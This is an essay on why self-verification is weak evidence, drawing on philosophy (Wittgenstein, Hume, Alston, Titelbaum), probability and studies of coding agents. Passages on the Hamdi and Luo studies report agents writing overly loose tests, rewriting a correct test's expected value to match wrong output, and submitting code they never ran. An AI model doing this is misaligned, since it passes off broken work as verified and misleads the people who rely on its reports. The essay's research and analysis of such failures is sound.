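# Why claims need checking from outside: self-verification and its limits in people and language models

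## The claim and the argument for it

In self-verification, the reasoner that produced a claim also judges whether it is true. People do this when they reread their own work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do it when prompted to review an answer they have just given. Philosophers have long doubted the value of such checks, and computer scientists have more recently begun to measure it.

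When a mathematician rereads her proof the next morning, a step that looked obvious the day before may well look obvious again, so she can miss the same gap twice. This can happen even though everything she needs to check the proof is on the page.

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools) writes a function, writes some tests for it, runs them, and ends with the message "all tests pass". The result doesn't depend only on the model's judgement, because the computer did run the tests, but the agent chose the tests and the answers they expect. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They rebuilt the machine's state at the point where each agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official grader on it. When the agent's own checks had found no error, the solution was correct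 only 51.52% of the time on average.

A person says that a friend's wedding took place on 12 June, wonders whether that is right, thinks back, and arrives at 12 June again. Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses nearly the same case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where a man tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein replies that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and that a remembered page cannot confirm a remembered time unless the memory of the page can also be tested. He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true.

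### External checks and grounding

An external check is a test whose result depends on something other than the claimant's own judgement of the claim, such as looking up a train time in a printed timetable. Where the test takes place matters very little. A second copy of a newspaper is outside the reader's head, but it can't confirm what the first copy says because it contains the same mistakes. His own old diary entry can correct him because he wrote it before his memory changed.

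When the coding agent tests its program, the program runs outside the model, but the model chooses the tests. Luo and colleagues call the whole process "self-verification", but the narrower sense of the term has the advantage of separating these two parts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction based on the source of the feedback. They use "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where a model revises its answer using only the question and its own earlier text. They count feedback from people, other models, tools or reference sources as external. An external check isn't necessarily a good one, because any check can give a false pass, which is the approval of a false claim.

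For the purpose of checking, a claim is grounded when it depends on evidence, so that it would change if the evidence changed. Suppose a person reads the date of a wedding from the invitation. If the invitation had a different date on it, he would give that date instead, so his claim is grounded in the invitation.

The same word has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is about how words or symbols get their meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the question of how an artificial system's symbols could mean anything in themselves, apart from how people interpret them. Harnad's example is a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary that defines every word in more Chinese. A sentence can have a definite meaning and still lack evidence, as when a speaker makes up "the train leaves at 9:40."

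"Grounding" is also a product term. Google offers developers a feature called "Grounding with Google Search", in which the model determines whether a search would help, generates queries, and returns an answer with links attached to specific passages. Readers can use the links to check the answer, but the links don't establish that the answer depended on what the pages say. If the model would have given the same answer regardless of the pages, the answer is not grounded in them, even if it cites them.

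### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a system trained on text to produce text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. When it answers without tools, it can draw on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on the text in front of it, which includes the question and whatever the model has already written. A request to "check your answer" lengthens that text but adds no new facts. A tool can add them by supplying the contents of a file, the output of a program, or a web page from after the model's training data ended. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a much stronger claim, that a model's output is by default ungrounded in outside reality and that adding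 documents and tools makes such systems more convincing but not more knowledgeable. The case against self-verification needs only the weaker claim that, after training, a model receives no new information about the world unless a tool or a person supplies it.

### Claims that thought can settle and claims that it cannot

How much the lack of an outside check matters depends on the claim. Thought alone can in principle settle whether a column of figures adds up to 4,310, or whether each line of a proof follows from the lines before it, because the reasoner already has all the information needed, though they may handle it badly. Finding out what a file contains or whether a drug works takes information the reasoner may not have, and careful reasoning can't make up for never having opened the file.

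In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes an engineer who wants to justify the dimensions of an imagined bridge by carrying out loading tests on the material, also in his imagination. Wittgenstein insists that imagining the result of an experiment is not the same as obtaining one. Whatever result the engineer pictures comes from what he already believes about the material.

Many claims fall between these. In principle, someone with the full source code and the rules of the programming language can determine by reasoning alone whether a function meets its specification. In practice, the answer may also depend on which version of a library is installed, which somebody has to look up. The wedding date is also a mixed case. If the person remembers that the ceremony was on a Saturday and can work out that 12 June was a Tuesday that year, he has caught an error by reasoning from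 evidence he already had.

### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the argument against relying on self-verification runs as follows.

1. A check supports a claim only so far as it would have come out differently had the claim been false.
2. A reasoner checking itself tends to repeat its own errors.
3. Further thought adds no information about the world beyond the evidence already held.
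4. So self-checking alone is weak support, and for many factual claims it is no support.

Premise 1 is easiest to see when a test is too loose to catch an error. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave coding agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, the method engineers use to compute how structures bend and stretch. They collected 249 runs in which the agent's submitted code failed an independent benchmark. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna had to compute how far a solid body moves under load. It wrote a test with a tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. The agent's code passed its own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

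Most tests are better than that, and the premise allows for degrees. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, when an agent's own checks reported an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time, because correct solutions seldom set off an alarm. Nearly four in ten wrong solutions, however, went undetected. A failed self-check was therefore strong evidence and a passed one was weak. (Probability theory expresses the difference as a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a result is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.)

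The main objection to premise 1 comes from mathematics. A true theorem could not have been false, so it is unclear what "had the claim been false" would mean in its case. Yet a careful reading of the proof seems to support the theorem.

Premise 2 is that the cause of the first mistake is often still at work during the check. Another agent in the Hamdi and colleagues collection, running Kimi K3, had to compute the stress in a material loaded past the point where it springs back. It misread what one of the material's parameters meant, then used that reading both to write the code and to work out the correct results for its tests. Every test passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed. Code and tests shared an unexamined assumption or error in 71 of the 249 runs, or 28.5%. The sample includes only failures, so it shows how self-checks go wrong but not how often. The figure also depends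 on classifications by language models. Three models agreed completely on 104 runs, and a fourth decided the rest.

One objection to premise 2 is that many errors are slips. Someone who forgets to carry a digit on Monday is not especially likely to forget the same digit on Tuesday. A reasoner can also compare its own judgements with one another. Garrett gives an example in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, which he credits to the philosopher Crispin Wright. A diarist invents private names for his sensations and notices that S1, S2 and S3 always come in that order. One day he records S1 and then, immediately afterwards, what is plainly S3. He now has reason to think, without anyone else telling him, that he misnamed the earlier sensation.

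Huang and colleagues express the idea behind premise 3 when they ask why a language model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. They suggest that an instruction to review works as one more prompt. On a reasoning task, it may add nothing that helps with the question, and it may even lead the model away from a good answer. They also found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which gave the model outside information.

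The usual reply to premise 3 is that someone can have evidence without having worked out what it implies. A detective who goes over the same facts a third time may notice an implication she had missed. Similarly, a language model's weights contain far more information than any one answer shows, and a second pass may bring out something relevant that the first left out.

The conclusion has two halves because the premises apply differently to different claims. When a model reviews its own claim about a file it has never opened, it can use only what it already had (premise 3). The review would come out the same whatever the file contained, so it lends the claim no support (premise 1). The mathematician has all the evidence in front of her, so only premise 2 counts against her second reading, and it weakens the support that reading gives without removing it.

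Critics of the conclusion say that the argument proves too much. Garrett cites the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who made the point about the correct use of words. Ayer accepted that other people can correct a speaker, but argued that their agreement ultimately rests on what each of them remembers and how things appear to each of them. The traveller who consults the printed timetable at the station still has to read it himself. If a person's judgement is unfit to check itself, it also seems unfit to take in the result of an outside check, and requiring a further check on every check would lead to an endless series of checks.

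### What an outside check can supply

A check from outside may supply new information, independent error, or a verdict that the claimant cannot alter. Few checks supply all three.

New information is the simplest of these. Opening the file, reading the printed timetable or running a drug trial gives the claimant a fact that reflection would not have produced. Claims that thought cannot settle can be checked only with new information.

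A checker's errors are independent of the claimant's if the checker is no more likely to make a mistake where the claimant has made one. Such a checker can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than the claimant. Hamdi and colleagues tried to achieve something like this by having one agent write the code and another write tests from the task description. The tester could run the compiled program but could not see the source code or the coder's conversation. In one run, the coder had compared its program with a known exact solution and found a discrepancy of only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The tester tried other loads and other meshes (the grids that divide up the structure), and seven of its 15 tests failed. After several corrections, the program passed all 27 of the tester's checks and then the benchmark. The separation was incomplete because both agents were language models working from the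 same description. Of the 170 programs that such pairs submitted, 16 failed the benchmark.

It matters that the claimant cannot alter the verdict, because claimants can often explain away results they dislike. In 30 of the 249 failed runs (12.0%), the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test, or its reading of the result, instead of the code. On a different stress calculation, Kimi K3 had a test with the correct expected value, but when its code disagreed with the test, it replaced that value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In the two-agent arrangement, the coder could not do this because only the tester could edit the tests or approve a submission. The approval must also apply to the version that is finally submitted. In 15 of the failed runs, the agent changed its code after the last test and submitted a version it had never run.

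A check can have some of these benefits without the others. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It gives the mathematician no new information about the world, but any errors it makes have little to do with hers, and her confidence in a step doesn't affect whether the program accepts it. A photograph of the wedding invitation gives the forgetful guest new information, but he may still misread the date. The reader can't alter the second copy of the morning paper, but it carries the same report as the first, so it gives him no new information and repeats any errors.

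## Can a mind certify its own reliability?

The worry that every check needs a further check is much older than Ayer. David Hume gave the most drastic version in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that if people followed reason alone, examining their own reliability would leave them with no beliefs.

### Hume's regress

Hume argues that all knowledge turns into probability, and he begins with arithmetic and proof. The rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so anyone who reaches a result must also judge how often their reasoning has been right in the past. Someone who gets one in twenty long sums wrong should be about 95% sure of their latest total.

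No mathematician, on his account, fully trusts a new result as soon as she has found it. Her confidence grows each time she runs over the proof, grows more when her friends approve it, and is highest when the whole learned world accepts it. Hume describes this as adding new probabilities to the old one. He doesn't explain why friends add more than another reading does, but a likely reason is that a friend may stumble at a step the author has stopped noticing. (Kant, Mill and Peirce later gave their own reasons for testing beliefs against other people's.)

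Merchants with long accounts don't rely on the accountant's skill alone, but also on what Hume calls "the artificial structure of the accompts". He doesn't describe this structure, but double-entry bookkeeping fits. The clerk enters every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit. If he writes 540 for 450 in one place, the two totals will differ and he will find out about the slip, even though he is no better at copying figures. But if he misreads the invoice and enters 540 in both places, the books will balance and the mistake will stay.

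So far, checking has made people more confident. The regress begins when Hume asks how reliable the person checking is. This second judgement, about one's own reliability, also comes from a fallible mind. Rationally, we must then make a third judgement, about how well we estimate our own reliability, then a fourth about the third, and so on. Hume holds that each new doubt weakens the original belief, even when the verdict is favourable, because the verdict is itself only probable. He concludes that belief must shrink to nothing, because nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions.

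Hume did not think this happens to anyone. He wrote that nature has determined us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel", and he thought that after the first round or two the doubts become too strained and faint to affect what we believe. He used the argument to show that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning. He still thought the reasoning was sound as far as it went, but many of his readers have disagreed.

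### Does the belief shrink to nothing?

Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume's, thought that a favourable verdict on one's own reliability should make one more confident. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, explains that Hume may have been thinking of a message passed along a chain of people, where each extra person could introduce an error. Checking can also work like hearing from new witnesses, and even a witness who is right only 51% of the time adds a little support. The philosopher David Stove called Hume's regress argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". David Owen quotes this remark in *Scepticism with regard to Reason* and adds that Reid, for all his criticism, agreed with Hume that reason cannot defend reason.

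Hume's claim that endless reductions must bring confidence down to nothing is false as it stands. Suppose someone starts out certain, and the first doubt lowers their confidence by 0.1, the second by 0.01, the third by 0.001, and so on. The losses add up to one ninth, so confidence never falls below about 0.89. Hume's conclusion does follow if each doubt removes a fixed proportion of the confidence that is left. At a loss of 1% each time, confidence falls to about 0.37 after a hundred rounds and to almost nothing after a thousand. Hume's argument is therefore incomplete, because he gives no reason why the doubts should not get smaller.

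Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, find a more basic mistake in the usual way of spelling the argument out, which is to multiply the probabilities together. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500, which is correct. He thinks the probability that he is right is at least three quarters, but he isn't sure of that estimate either. Multiplication counts only the cases in which the estimate is sound. It leaves out the cases in which the estimate is wrong and the total is right anyway, perhaps because two slips cancelled each other out. The full calculation has two terms:

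P(total right) = P(right if estimate sound) × P(estimate sound) + P(right if estimate unsound) × P(estimate unsound)

Suppose Maurice's total has a 0.9 probability of being right if the estimate is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. If he is sure of the estimate, the probability that the total is right is 0.9, but if he is only 0.9 sure, it falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.86. Atkinson and Peijnenburg repeat this step for further levels of doubt, then do the same for a less confident Maurice, who begins with even odds and uses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 instead.

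| Levels of doubt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Maurice | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.83334 | 5/6 |
| Less confident Maurice | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.5999 | 0.6 |

The first row falls but levels off well above zero, and the second row rises. In both, the difference that each further doubt makes shrinks to nothing.

Sometimes doubt about one's own reliability doesn't lower the estimate even at the first step. A man who thinks he gets 90% of his sums right may admit that his true rate is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. His chance of getting the next sum right is the average of the two, which is still 90%. His doubt should make him readier to revise that figure when new results come in, but it gives him no reason to lower it now. If he learns that people usually overrate themselves, he should lower it, but only by as much as he thinks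 he has overrated himself.

Owen thinks that calculations like these miss Hume's point. If the probability of a claim fell to zero, he argues, the person would become certain that the claim was false. On Owen's reading, Hume instead describes an idea losing its force and liveliness until it is no longer a belief. Millican partly answers this objection by pointing out that zero means indifference on Hume's own scale. Hume measures evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones, and Millican divides the result by the total, so 95 successes and 5 failures give 0.9 and an even split gives 0. Owen may well be right about what Hume meant, but his reading doesn't save the argument. Hume claims that endless reductions would use up any finite quantity, but liveliness, like probability, could fall by smaller and smaller amounts without running out.

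### Is there a duty to keep doubting?

Even if each doubt did some damage, Hume would still need to show that people ought to go through them all. Ted Morris, who defends Hume, says it would be dogmatic to examine one's first judgement but exempt the second. Millican replies with a practical example in which he has solved a quadratic equation, a wrong answer will cost him $1,000, and someone offers to insure him against the loss. By his records, he gets such equations right 95% of the time, so the insurance is worth $50 to him.

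If he now doubts the 95%, the sensible response, according to Millican, is to count the records again. Doubting his skill at estimating would help only if he knew something about that skill, for example that his past estimates were always three percentage points too high. He should then use 92%, and the insurance would be worth $80, but his answer to the equation would stay the same. If he went on to doubt how well he judges his own skill, he would almost certainly have no record to consult, and so no basis for another correction. Hume himself had told people to judge their reasoning by its track record, and the track record of endless self-doubt is very poor. Millican suspects that Hume came to see this, because the argument doesn't appear in his *Enquiry* of 1748.

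To know that he solved 95% of his past equations correctly, the person in the example also has to know which of his answers were right, a complication Millican mentions and sets aside. If he checks by solving the equations again, he is using the same ability whose record he wants to measure. To get even the first of Hume's corrections right, he needs feedback from elsewhere, such as a teacher's marks, a computer, or some practical result that depends on the answer.

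### Arguing in a circle

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named the problem of relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. In Alston's example, one person looks out of the kitchen window and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. A second person checks the belief by looking out of the same window. A long list of beliefs confirmed this way might seem to show that perception is reliable, but every confirmation relies on somebody's perception.

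These arguments for the reliability of perception have premises about goldfinches, trees and the like, none of which states that perception is reliable. But nobody could accept those premises without already trusting perception in practice. Alston thinks it plausible that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of memory, introspection or reasoning would likewise have to use that same faculty.

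In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used an example to show how badly self-verification can go wrong. Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne drives a car with a working fuel gauge that she has never tested. On Monday the gauge reads full, so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday it reads half, so she believes that the tank is half full and notes another success. After many days, she infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

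The problem can arise even without the last step, where she generalises from a run of cases. In Titelbaum's version, she somehow knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single reading is enough for her to "discover" that it is always right.

Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, a working gauge justifies Roxanne's belief about the tank even though she has no idea whether the gauge works. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for every theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. Requiring people to establish a source's reliability first would avoid the problem, but nobody could do this for perception without using perception. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to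 rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum starts from an old idea, close to premise 1 of the argument against self-verification, that no investigation can support a claim it had no chance of undermining. He calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". In such an investigation, a person starts with no justification for a claim. She knows in advance that the investigation will give her no evidence against the claim and that, if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification can't allow such investigations, apart from some odd cases involving things like memory loss.

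Whether a check is a real test depends on whether the person knows the outcome in advance. A man who drills for oil where there is oil is bound to find it, but his drilling is a real test because he doesn't know this beforehand. Roxanne doesn't know what the gauge will read tomorrow, especially if her brother drives the car and refills it when she isn't looking, but she does know that she will count whatever it reads as correct.

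In another of Titelbaum's examples, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests to the court, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king will hear stories of conquest either way, so they can't settle the question, even if every one of them is true. The coding agent described earlier created much the same problem when it rewrote a correct test to match its own wrong output, because its program could not fail the new test.

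Wittgenstein's man with several copies of the morning paper is in the same position as Roxanne and the king, because he knows before he pays for the second copy that it will agree with the first. An extra copy could help him only if a smudge had made a figure in the first unreadable. Ten different newspapers would not help much either if they had all reprinted the same agency's story, but a rival paper with its own reporter at the scene might have contradicted it. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* lists another question from the same run of remarks: why can't my right hand give my left hand money? The right hand can pass over the coins and the left can even write a receipt, but I have no more money than before.

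### The case for trusting oneself

None of this means that people should stop trusting themselves, and some philosophers think they couldn't. Richard Foley argues that nobody can defend their own faculties without using them, so all inquiry involves some self-trust without an argument to justify it. Linda Zagzebski agrees that self-trust is unavoidable, and holds that it isn't irrational to keep trusting oneself after noticing this. Both also think that self-trust gives people a reason to trust others, whose faculties are much like their own. If they are right, self-trust doesn't give people a reason to keep an opinion that others have checked and disagree with.

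Alston goes further and argues that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Someone who infers from a list of true perceptual beliefs that perception is reliable must be justified in holding those beliefs. Alston argues that she can be, without first being justified in thinking perception reliable, so the circle isn't fatal. To justify her belief that there is a tree in front of her, it may be enough that there appears to be one and that she has no particular reason to doubt it. Demanding more, he argues, leads to a regress. If the appearance can justify her belief only together with a further belief that such appearances are reliable, then that combination should need another belief to support it, and so on.

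According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many current theories of knowledge allow people to gain knowledge from epistemically circular arguments. Ernest Sosa, for example, holds that people can use perception and reasoning to learn how those same faculties work and why they deserve trust. He thinks the circle is unavoidable, but that people understand more at the end than at the beginning. Michael Bergmann thinks the harm depends on the state of mind of the person arguing. If she already doubts a source, or ought to, she can't use it to settle the doubt, but otherwise the circle need not be harmful.

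Bergmann's distinction matters for self-checking because people often check a claim when they have begun to doubt it. A driver who suspects that her gauge is stuck gains nothing by looking at it again. Someone who rechecks a sum is usually better placed because she doubts the total, not her ability to add, and can use that ability to look for a mistake.

Alston admits that a circular argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because such a person will reject its premises. He also claims only that, if perception does justify beliefs, the circularity doesn't stop the argument from working. Lynch and Silva report that Alston was uneasy about circular arguments, and they argue that his view has more serious problems than he thought. One problem is that a fortune-teller can draw up an impressive list of successes by asking her crystal ball whether its past predictions came true.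 Her argument fails on Alston's account because crystal balls don't give anyone a good reason to believe anything, but she won't find that out by asking the ball.

Unlike Roxanne's procedure, however, perception can expose some of its own errors, even though people can check it only by using it. When Alston imagines the list of perceptual beliefs, he supposes that 97% turn out to be true, which means that 3% of the time someone looked again and found a mistake. Roxanne's list would always show 100%. People use their senses on separate occasions and from different angles, and the results can conflict, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. The errors perception can't expose are those that affect every observation in the same way.

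### Who checks the checker?

Instruments would not help the traveller who has to read the timetable for himself, because he would have to read the instruments too. Suppose Alston's second observer sets up a camera instead of going to the window. Someone must still look at the photographs. If another instrument reads them, someone must read that instrument, and according to Alston the process ends with a person's senses however many instruments are added. A language model that runs a program is in much the same position, because it has to interpret the output as more text. An external check can therefore look like another form of self-check.

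This is partly true. A dipstick doesn't help someone who can't read it, and someone who can may still reject the reading. Roxanne, for example, can always decide that the dipstick is bent if its reading differs from her gauge's.

But she doesn't decide how wet it is. If the gauge reads full and the tank is half empty, half of the dipstick will come up dry, whatever she expected. She uses the same eyes to read the gauge and the dipstick, and in that sense the same mind is judging both. The difference is that one procedure could have surprised her and the other could not. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers often recommend "independent" checks like the dipstick without saying much about what makes them independent. His own test gives at least a minimum condition, which is that she must not know beforehand that the result will be favourable. (How far a favourable result should then raise her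 confidence depends on its likelihood ratio.)

Reading a result is also usually easier than making the judgement it tests. The merchant's clerk may make a mistake when adding two long columns, but he will seldom misjudge whether 8,214 and 8,304 are the same number. Suppose that Roxanne's gauge is wrong on one day in ten and that she misreads the dipstick once in a hundred times. If the errors are independent, both will happen on the same day only about once in a thousand days. They would coincide more often if they had a common cause, such as a dark garage in which she misreads both.

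The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath answered the demand that someone check everything at once by comparing people improving their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while they stand on the others. Similarly, Roxanne can check each thing she relies on, but never all of them at once. She can test the gauge while she relies on her eyes, and an optician can test her eyes while she relies on her hearing to follow his questions.

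One objection to Neurath's picture is that false beliefs can also fit together well. A man convinced that his neighbours are plotting against him may keep repairing his theory for years, explaining their friendliness as cunning and their absence as preparation. Coherence isn't enough if he can make any evidence fit. He needs to test his theory against outcomes he can't arrange, some of which would count against it, and he does better if he says in advance which ones would.

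Such results can reveal even a fault that affects every look in the same way. A man who can't tell red from green won't discover this by looking more closely at strawberries. But if he watches two friends sort a basket of them without consulting each other, he may notice that they make the same two piles from berries that all look alike to him. He can then taste the berries and find that one pile is sweet and the other sour. He has used only his own eyes, memory and tongue, but together they have revealed a fault that his eyes alone could not. It's unlikely that his memory and sense of taste are also faulty in ways that happen to match, but he can't rule that out completely.

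Alston compares justifying a belief to tying it down with a rope. People can tie down any particular belief securely, but they can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on. So nobody can conclusively certify their own reliability, even with an outside check. Hume's merchant can't prove that his clerk is reliable, or that he himself is fit to judge. But his books won't balance if the clerk writes 540 on one side and 450 on the other, so he can catch that error. Roxanne can't catch an error this way as long as she looks only at the gauge, because she has nothing to compare it with.

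## How much a second look by the same reasoner is worth

Roxanne's procedure is worthless because she counts every reading as correct. Most self-checks are better, since people and language models sometimes reject their own answers. How much such a check is worth depends on how often it passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to use with odds, so that a claim with a 60% chance of being true has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. When the claim passes a check, the odds change as follows:

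odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the checker passes 95% of true claims but also 80% of false ones. The ratio is then about 1.19, and a pass raises the odds that a claim is true from 1.5 to 1.78, or from a 60% chance to about 64%. In a thousand such claims, 570 of the 600 true ones pass, but so do 320 of the 400 false ones. If the checker still passes 95% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, 80 of the 400 false claims pass. The ratio is then 4.75, and a pass raises the chance to about 88%.

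The two checkers accept true claims equally often, so they differ only in how often they pass false ones. This makes it hard for people to rate their own checking. A man may remember many times when he reread his work, approved it and turned out to be right, but he can use those cases only to estimate the top of the fraction, which is how often he approves correct work. The bottom is how often he approves mistakes, and he learns of those only when something else exposes them. Among the coding agents that Luo and colleagues studied, nearly four in ten wrong solutions got past the agent's own checks, so the ratio for a pass could not have been much above 2.5.

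For those agents, a failed check was stronger evidence than a passed one. The same is true of the lenient checker that passes 80% of false claims. It rejects 30 of the 600 true claims and 80 of the 400 false ones, so a rejected claim has a 27% chance of being true, down from 60% before the check. A pass raises that chance by only four points, to 64%.

Bayes' rule also helps with the objection that a theorem could not have been false. The mathematician can estimate her rate of false passes from the fraction of her past faulty proofs that survived a second reading, without having to imagine a world in which her theorem fails.

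### Checking twice

A second pass again multiplies the odds that the claim is true, this time by a new ratio. That ratio is the chance that a true claim will pass again after passing once, divided by the same chance for a false claim. If the checker makes the same judgement every time, both chances are 1, so the ratio is 1 and further passes don't change the odds.

| False claims passed | After one pass | After a second pass with independent errors | After a second pass that repeats the first |
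|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| 20% | 88% | 97% | 88% |

Most real second looks fall between the last two columns. If the lenient checker approves all the true claims again but catches one in twenty of the false claims it missed the first time, the chance that an approved claim is true rises from 64% to about 65%. Someone who treated the two passes as independent would expect a rise of four points.

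### What thinking can add

Premise 3, that further thought adds no information about the world, has an exact counterpart in information theory. Let W be the state of the world, E the evidence someone holds about it, and T whatever they produce by thinking about that evidence. The *data processing inequality* is then

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; E)

where I(W; E) is the mutual information between W and E, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The inequality holds whenever T depends on the world only through E.

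If a friend tosses a coin in the next room and calls out the result correctly 90% of the time, a listener who trusts the call will also be right 90% of the time. The listener can think longer, or write out arguments for heads and for tails, but can't do better than 90% without more evidence, such as by looking at the coin. Randomness doesn't help either, so a language model that writes ten different reviews of the same answer has no more information about a file it hasn't opened than it had before the first review.

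The inequality limits what the evidence contains, but a reasoner rarely extracts everything its evidence implies. The number 8051 determines its own factors, so in information theory someone told the number has no uncertainty left about them. Almost anyone would still have to work out that they are 83 and 97, which is easy to see once you notice that 8051 is 90² − 7². Kolter and Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this gap as one of three apparent paradoxes in information theory. They propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argue that computation can create information for such an observer.

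Thinking again can therefore help most in mathematics, where the evidence already determines the answer but the reasoner may not have found it. It can't help the man listening to the coin toss, who already uses all the information in the call.

### A different procedure in the same head

Someone who has factored 8051 into 83 and 97 by trying one prime after another can check the result by multiplying: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8051. This check requires no new evidence or second person, but it is much better than repeating the divisions. If he had written 87 instead of 97, the product would have been 7221, and it is hard to think of a slip in the division that would cause a matching one in the multiplication.

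Suppose someone factors 8051 into 83 times 97, then checks the answer by multiplying. The two procedures are only partly independent. If they copied the number down wrongly, they would factor the wrong number and then confirm those factors. If they believe that seven eights are 54, that mistake may spoil both calculations. The multiplication also tests only whether 83 times 97 is 8051, and would come out right even if one of the factors could be divided further.

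Checking the factors is also far less work than finding them. Trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, while the check takes one multiplication. Many answers, such as a filled-in crossword or a solved equation, are easier to check than to produce, and a reasoner who couldn't reliably find the answer may still recognise it. But somebody who claims that 8053 is prime has no factors to multiply. If he used trial division, he has to go through all 24 primes up to 89 again, with the same chances of a slip. Checking a claim that something doesn't exist, such as another solution or a remaining bug in a program, often means repeating the search in the same way.

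Even a different procedure can miss the errors a reasoner is most likely to make. Bookkeepers used to check sums by casting out nines, which compares the remainders left when the figures are divided by nine. The method catches about eight in nine errors of random size. But swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so the method never catches a clerk who writes 540 for 450. For a clerk who mostly makes this kind of mistake, passing the check has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

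### Slips and systematic errors

The clerk's swapped digits may be a slip, but if he has misunderstood which column the figure belongs in, he will put it in the wrong column every time. Statisticians separate random error from systematic error, and repetition affects the two quite differently. For the average of n independent measurements,

expected squared error = (systematic error)² + (random variance) / n

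A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too heavy, and also varies by about 1 kg between readings, has an expected squared error of about 5 kg², with 4 from the constant error and 1 from the variation. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the total to about 4.01. The average is still about 2 kg too high, but with a hundred readings clustered around it, the owner may feel surer of his weight. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, noting that drawing more answers may reduce the variation between them while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

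Majority voting is the equivalent of averaging for questions with discrete answers. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between two answers, err independently, and are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Developers apply this to a single language model by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and keeping the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, often works. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) cites gains of up to 18 percentage points on reasoning tests.

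How much voting helps depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose three models each answer 60% of two-choice questions correctly. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so with enough votes it gets nearly all of them right. The second always gets the same 60% right and the same 40% wrong, so voting doesn't change its score. The third has a 70% chance on three quarters of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Voting raises its overall score from 60% to about 75%, but lowers its score on the remaining quarter from 30% to nearly zero.

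A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. Adding more attempts at that correlation can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The report also describes an attempt to make one model's errors less alike by telling it to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This didn't work, although it is much like what the man does when he multiplies to check his division. Perhaps the instructions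 changed how the model set out its solution more than they changed what it got wrong.

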